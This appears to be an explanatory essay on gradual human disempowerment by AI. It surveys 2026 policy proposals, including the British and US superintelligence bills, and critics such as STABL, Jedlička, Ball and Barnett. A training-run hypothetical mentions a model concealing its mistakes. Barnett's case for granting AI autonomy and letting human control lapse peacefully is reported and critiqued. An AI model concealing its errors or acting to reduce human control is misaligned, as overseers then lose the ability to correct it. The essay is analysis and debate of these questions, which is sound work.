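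According to Common Dreams, Kokotajlo also told the journalist Stephen Witt that the law should require AI researchers to post information about training runs in a public database that anyone could monitor in real time. He compares it to air traffic control. Academics, auditors, non-profits and rival companies could then raise the alarm. If a company reported that a model in training had started to conceal its mistakes, for example, outsiders could ask about it before the company sold the model to hospitals.

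Publishing too much detail from the records might also speed up the race, because rivals could copy it. Records of training runs wouldn't cover what happened after release, when a hospital, for example, might stop employing people who could do the work without the model.

### David Krueger's campaign

Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has moved furthest from research into campaigning. By January 2026 he was the founding chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit, and still a professor at the University of Montreal. Evitable aims to "inform and organize the public" about AI's risks to society and to end the race to develop superintelligence. Its core message is that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice", and it relies on media appearances and public messaging.

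This message directly addresses one part of the paper. If people believe that nobody can stop automation, unions have little reason to bargain over it and voters have little reason to ask candidates about it. However, Evitable's short mission statement mentions "societal-scale risks" but not gradual disempowerment. In an essay on human resilience, Krueger (2026) argues that preventing extinction should come first, because other efforts would mean nothing if humanity died out.

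### What campaigners and lawmakers proposed in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The letter does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

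The open letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it.

The British and American bills go much further. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British one with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

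| Proposal | What it would do | How long it would last | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Develop tools to control the pace of AI research | No limit on development proposed | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| British bill | Ban superintelligence and restrict steps towards it | Permanent | No government support; second reading scheduled for 13 November 2026 |
| US bill, pause | Stop training of advanced AI | Until a new department has staff and safety rules | In committee in November 2026 |
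| US bill, ban | Ban superintelligence | Permanent | In committee in November 2026 |

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI's draft of the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

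The word "displace" comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment. But if ministers willingly followed an AI adviser for years, a court might struggle to find that the system had displaced them or damaged national security. The list of authorities also leaves out Parliament and the courts, and doesn't cover people's influence over the economy or culture.

The draft's rules on "precursors" may matter more. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four abilities: hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the AI can do it independently, which includes cases where a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". So if a loan officer approves every recommendation, the officer's signature alone wouldn't count as human control. The rule on acquiring money could restrict AI that runs a business and uses the profits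 to buy more computers, an early step towards Critch and Russell's "production web".

Developing superintelligence or intentionally pursuing automated AI research would be a crime. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The government declined to support the bill but was considering narrower security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because bills from individual members rarely become law.

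Burnham has since taken up part of the campaigners' argument. On 30 November, he called for an international "Manchester Compact" under which people would always keep control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants it agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four "guardrails" cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban or a pause.

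### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

The bill's sponsors appear to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released on 3 September, included AI that only matched people across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the introduced bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Neither definition covers thousands of ordinary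 systems that together displace people.

The temporary pause would probably affect the economy more. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice the pause's threshold, so the pause would cover most leading models. Developers couldn't train or fine-tune covered systems or deploy unreleased ones. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* notes an exception for changes that remove dangerous abilities or disable a system. A hospital could apparently keep using a model already on the market, but its supplier couldn't train the model further to take over staff scheduling.

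A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules and approve advanced models. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, and some other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the Trump administration opposes compulsory licences for new models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November, which could improve the bill's chances. But the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and the president could still veto it.

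### Would slowing down help?

Pausing AI development helps only if people use the extra time. Suppose AI will make most workers dispensable in five years, and a country needs six years to write and test new rules on who owns the companies that profit. A two-year pause gives the country enough time if officials start now. If they wait until the pause ends, they will finish a year late, just as they would if they started now without a pause.

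None of the three proposals from 2026 includes a plan for how governments should use the time to protect people's bargaining power. The letter's stated purposes for the time are to address emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, according to a passage quoted by Reece (2026). The American pause would end once the new department had its staff and safety rules, even if wages had collapsed. Supporters can reply that a pause need not solve these problems itself, because it would give voters time to demand solutions while they still had influence, and would let unions bargain over existing machines instead of guessing at next year's.

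Existing AI may also be enough to displace many people, since companies could spend years finding uses for it. In a House of Lords debate in January, Baroness Kidron warned of dependence on infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit" (Hansard, 2026), and a pause in training wouldn't remove that dependence.

If AI development halted at today's level, companies would still need people for most physical work, and armies would still need soldiers, who could refuse an order. The implicit alignment that comes from this dependence on people would weaken but not disappear. A halt protects only the work that AI cannot yet do, so the argument for acting early is stronger for gradual disempowerment than it might seem.

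Enforcement could create the concentrated power that Forethought fears. The American department could decide which companies operated. It could also order them to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A president who controlled the department could favour loyal companies or exempt a secret government project. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would also require governments to monitor what scientists worked on.

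Campaigners can answer that an unregulated race also concentrates power, in whichever company wins. Some of their proposals also limit what the enforcers can do. ControlAI's draft would apply to the Crown as well as to companies, and officials could use their records on chip customers only to enforce the law. Kokotajlo's database would let outsiders check the government's claims. These protections would matter most in an international agreement, where each country would want proof that both rival governments and their companies were obeying the rules.

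Such an agreement is also the main answer to the objection that a country will fall behind if it stops alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies facing the same problem if they slow down alone. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts that a national law can't prevent another country from building superintelligence, and both bills would commit their governments to seek a global ban. Until rivals agree, a country that paused would accept a definite economic cost now for protection that depends on what other countries do.

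## Which groups dispute the diagnosis, and what do they study instead?

Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply, choosing contractors, setting prices and answering complaints. Someone who studies gradual disempowerment would worry that the residents had lost control of something they need. Some critics doubt this will happen, because they expect AI to spread too slowly or a more dramatic disaster to happen first. Others think the town could keep control by ordinary means, such as a contract that lets it take the work back. A few think the residents could lose control without being worse off.

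### Why some people expect something else

Some people who find gradual disempowerment unlikely are not optimistic about AI. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people avoid the argument by moving the difficult part elsewhere. For example, someone asked about wages might assume that the government will share out the profits of AI, and someone asked about the government might assume that voters will keep it honest. One reader gave a different reason for not engaging with the argument, which was that the scenario needs several uncertain things to happen together. The reader expected faster progress, more concentrated power and AI that is hard to align with any goal, and thought society was unlikely to keep its present shape long enough to decline gradually. Davidson raises similar doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

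Multiplying the probabilities of uncertain steps can make a scenario look less likely than it is. If an argument needs five developments and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is about 17%, but only if they are independent. Here they probably aren't, because a government that already relies on taxes from AI companies is more likely to let those companies write its rules.

### STABL

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and expects it to change society over decades. STABL's founders hold four main views:

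1. Advanced AI is a transformative technology with many uses and could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the speed at which AI improves.
3. Institutions, meaning the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, keep society stable but need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one. The most neglected is resilience, which reduces the harm when other defences fail.

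The founders reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. They also disagree with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them.

STABL's founders give the example of an enthusiast who claims that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic who answers that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic about the obstacle but want to know whether trials could be faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

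One of their first projects measures how close AI is to automating AI research. Most existing tests use tasks whose answers software can check, and the founders suspect that AI is improving much more slowly at open-ended work. Through a project called CRUX, they had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. They plan to repeat these tests with newer models.

This matters for the 2025 paper, whose argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all cognitive work. If AI stays poor at deciding which questions are worth asking, many people will keep essential jobs. A single round of rejected papers is weak evidence that AI will stay poor at this, because the next models may do better. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap persisted through several generations of models.

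STABL also plans to study defences outside AI models, including better security for power grids and other critical infrastructure. Whether resilience is neglected, as STABL claims, depends on what the word means. According to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". More than 50 experts contributed to the article, but they could not agree on a definition. Some meant restoring data after an AI agent had deleted it. Others meant being able to manage without a particular supplier's model, which is closer to keeping people in control.

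It is unclear who funds STABL. The Mozilla Foundation's profile *Sayash Kapoor* describes an earlier project that included a conference and essays on AI as normal technology, but doesn't cover the new organisation.

### Does slow adoption prevent the handover or only delay it?

New technologies often do spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economist Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century. They took about two more decades to reach half. The motors didn't pay off until factory owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked, which they eventually did.

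A simple calculation shows that slowing the handover of decisions to AI doesn't by itself change how it ends. Suppose that every year a country's organisations hand AI 10% of the decisions people still make, and people take back 5% of the decisions AI makes. The human share eventually settles at a third. At rates of 2% and 1%, it still settles at a third, but takes much longer to get there. If people never take anything back, their share falls towards zero at either speed. A slow handover therefore ends differently from a fast one only if people use the time to make it easier to reverse, or to put some decisions out of AI's reach.

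Slowness does make that easier. If insurers automated in the 2030s and courts only in the 2050s, legislators would have twenty years to see what had happened to policyholders before they changed the courts. But over forty years, everyone who had settled claims by hand would retire, and their successors might not realise that anything had changed.

Some of the obstacles that slow AI down are people with the power to refuse. A simulation that gives researchers an answer in a week instead of a year takes no influence from anyone. Abolishing the committee that can reject an unethical trial would also save time, but it would remove a human veto. STABL's founders criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice, which they see as defending existing arrangements for their own sake. Their research would be more useful to people worried about gradual disempowerment if they recorded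 who could still say no after each obstacle they study was removed.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would fight back. Kulveit and his co-authors describe changes that reinforce each other, as does Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026 with funding from the Czech education ministry, Jedlička argues that both accounts fail to allow for people who interpret what is happening to them, organise and force a change of course.

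Jedlička compares this to a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. People's response to AI will likewise depend on what they believe about it. Workers who blame AI for their redundancy may join a protest even if bad management was the real cause. Jedlička imagines one political camp whose members earn their living from AI and another whose members have lost work or independence because of it. He expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

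He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of superintelligence cause a sudden break in society before the technology arrives. The response must be strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so protest alone is not enough. The British and American bills to ban superintelligence are responses to such expectations, but neither has yet had that effect.

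The objection is only partly fair to the 2025 paper. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes forces that push back, such as elections, strikes and the "cultural antibodies" that societies slowly develop against spam or addictive video games. But its answer to whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it is "not necessarily", and it argues that AI would probably weaken their resistance.

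Jedlička is right that their answer is very general. They don't explain who would resist, at what stage, or why resistance would fail in every large country, although they describe a global and permanent loss. His criticism applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which riots break out once the collapse has begun, but years of unemployment and surveillance before it produce no movement strong enough to prevent it.

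His examples of resistance also have a weakness, because they come from times when powerful people needed those who resisted. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, which worked because the studios needed scripts. In the Swing Riots of the 1830s, English farm workers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that those riots were more successful than other machine-breaking of the period, since the machines did not return on their old scale. But the farmers still needed labourers for the harvest. A company that needed neither workers nor local goodwill would have less reason to give way.

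Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early. Jedlička is hopeful because many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be good at organising. But he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. By then, his account would closely resemble the 2025 paper's.

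### "The Silent Consensus"

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, finds the scenario plausible but refuses to accept it. In "The Silent Consensus", a Harvard lecture he published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2026, he says many people expect humans to give up their place as the main force in world affairs. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

Ball describes a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than any person could, even one using AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so they stop directing it. If this happens everywhere, the market may come to serve machines as much as people, even without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting this result.

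Ball calls this expectation a consensus because so few people can describe a convincing alternative. Some who share it look forward to life under kind and capable machines, while others dislike the idea but are resigned to it. He calls it silent because people mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. Their silence also makes his claim hard to check, and he relies on his own impressions. An anonymous survey of staff at AI companies could test whether he is right.

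He has little patience with people who say that AI is just a tool with no real understanding, which he considers a form of denial. He takes more seriously the objection that humans don't control the world now. He agrees that nobody runs the world from the centre, but says that no other species seriously competes with people for its resources, and he wants humans to keep that position.

Ball thinks people should keep control even if machines are cleverer, because people built civilisation and have a duty to look after it. He also points out that a citizen doesn't lose any rights because a neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that.

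He complains that the technology industry has many visions of future machines but none of future institutions. He wants institutions that would leave people in charge even when machines were much more intelligent. Some institutions already separate the right to decide from skill at deciding. A patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and a jury of amateurs can acquit someone a judge would have convicted. Similarly, a company's human directors could keep the final say over its largest investments even if its AI had a better record.

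But a right to decide isn't enough if using it is ruinous. The owners in Ball's example are free to overrule their AI systems, but they stop doing so because their competitors would overtake them. Juries don't face that pressure. In the United States, for example, the constitution gives people accused of serious crimes the right to a jury, and no court can win business by refusing one. Ball's principle would need similar rules for companies, and some agreement between countries to stop firms from moving to wherever the rules were weakest.

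### Could losing control be good?

Matthew Barnett disagrees with Ball about whether human control is worth defending. In a January 2025 comment on the forum post announcing Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. Aristocrats lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them stayed rich, most other people became better off, and few now regret the change.

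Barnett sets out the full argument in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. He uses "peaceful" to mean that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks but they keep their lives, property and legal rights. A future in which AI systems heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive, or stole all of humanity's wealth, would not qualify. He argues that what matters morally is the kind of mind something has, not whether it is made of cells or silicon. Parents let their children grow up, make their own choices and perhaps become powerful, and he sees no reason to deny the same freedom to an AI system with a comparable mind.

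To support this, Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them, and who would forcibly rewrite its preferences if it developed a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified, but he thinks AI alignment researchers are proposing much the same thing. He also makes the practical argument that AI systems with a legal way to pursue their goals would have less reason to rebel. He accepts that people should extend such freedoms slowly, since they know far less about AI than about children.

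No organisation appears to have adopted this moral argument as its official position. Barnett went on to co-found Mechanize in 2025, a start-up that aims to automate all work, but a company can pursue full automation without holding that AI deserves a share of power. An essay in Forethought's newsletter comes closer, arguing that handing decisions over to AI could be desirable even if people lose their say, because on some moral views the quality of a decision matters more than who makes it. People could keep the resources nearest to them and stay involved in the decisions they cared about most. The essay appears alongside the doubts of Davidson and others at Forethought, and doesn't commit the organisation to its view.

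Ian Turner asked Barnett on the forum what people could offer in trade to machines that did almost everything better. Barnett replied that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retirees do. Turner then asked what would happen if AI systems were also better investors.

Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year, while AI systems start with 1% and earn 20%, and everyone reinvests everything. After about 34 years, the AI systems own half. After about 69 years, people own only 1%, although they have nearly 29 times as much capital as they started with. This is roughly the outcome Barnett has in mind, with people much richer and much less important. Whether they could live well would depend on the price of things that investment cannot multiply, such as land, because they would be bidding against AI systems with 99% of the wealth.

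Barnett borrowed the comparison with the aristocracy from Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which uses it as a warning. Millidge points out that the aristocrats' wealth was in land, while the best returns came from factories and railways. Investors today can't easily avoid the same mistake, because a fund that tracks the largest companies misses the young ones where much of the growth happens. Millidge adds that new industries are hard for outsiders to understand, so the people running them keep some of the gains.

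Some readers answered that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived with their titles and money. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and very few of their descendants live on rents from land.

Another reader accused Barnett of surrendering in advance, arguing that any takeover becomes good by definition if people simply decide to care about whoever ends up in charge. This misses that Barnett's argument depends on AI systems having preferences or experiences that matter morally, not merely on their taking control. But nobody has shown that AI systems have these. If they don't, people would have given up control of the future to systems that cannot benefit from it. Barnett's advice to go slowly therefore matters more than he suggests, because people can give AI more freedom later but may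 be unable to take it back.

### What the aristocrats still had

The aristocrats lost their power to people who needed one another. Factory owners needed healthy workers and safe streets, workers needed food and schools for their children, and politicians needed votes from both. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The hospitals, shops and courts that grew up to serve these people also served aristocratic families that had lost their estates. Their sons could become lawyers, and their daughters could marry into industrial families.

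In an economy run by machines, people could lose that protection along with their power. AI systems don't need bread or schools, so the businesses that provide them to people would depend on what people could still afford to buy.

Barnett's retirees are in a similar position to the aristocrats. They can live without working partly because everyone else expects to grow old too, and because younger relatives who still work also vote. The law protects their pensions, and millions of people want that protection to last. If nobody worked, people would have to rely on the law alone, and on AI systems continuing to respect it.
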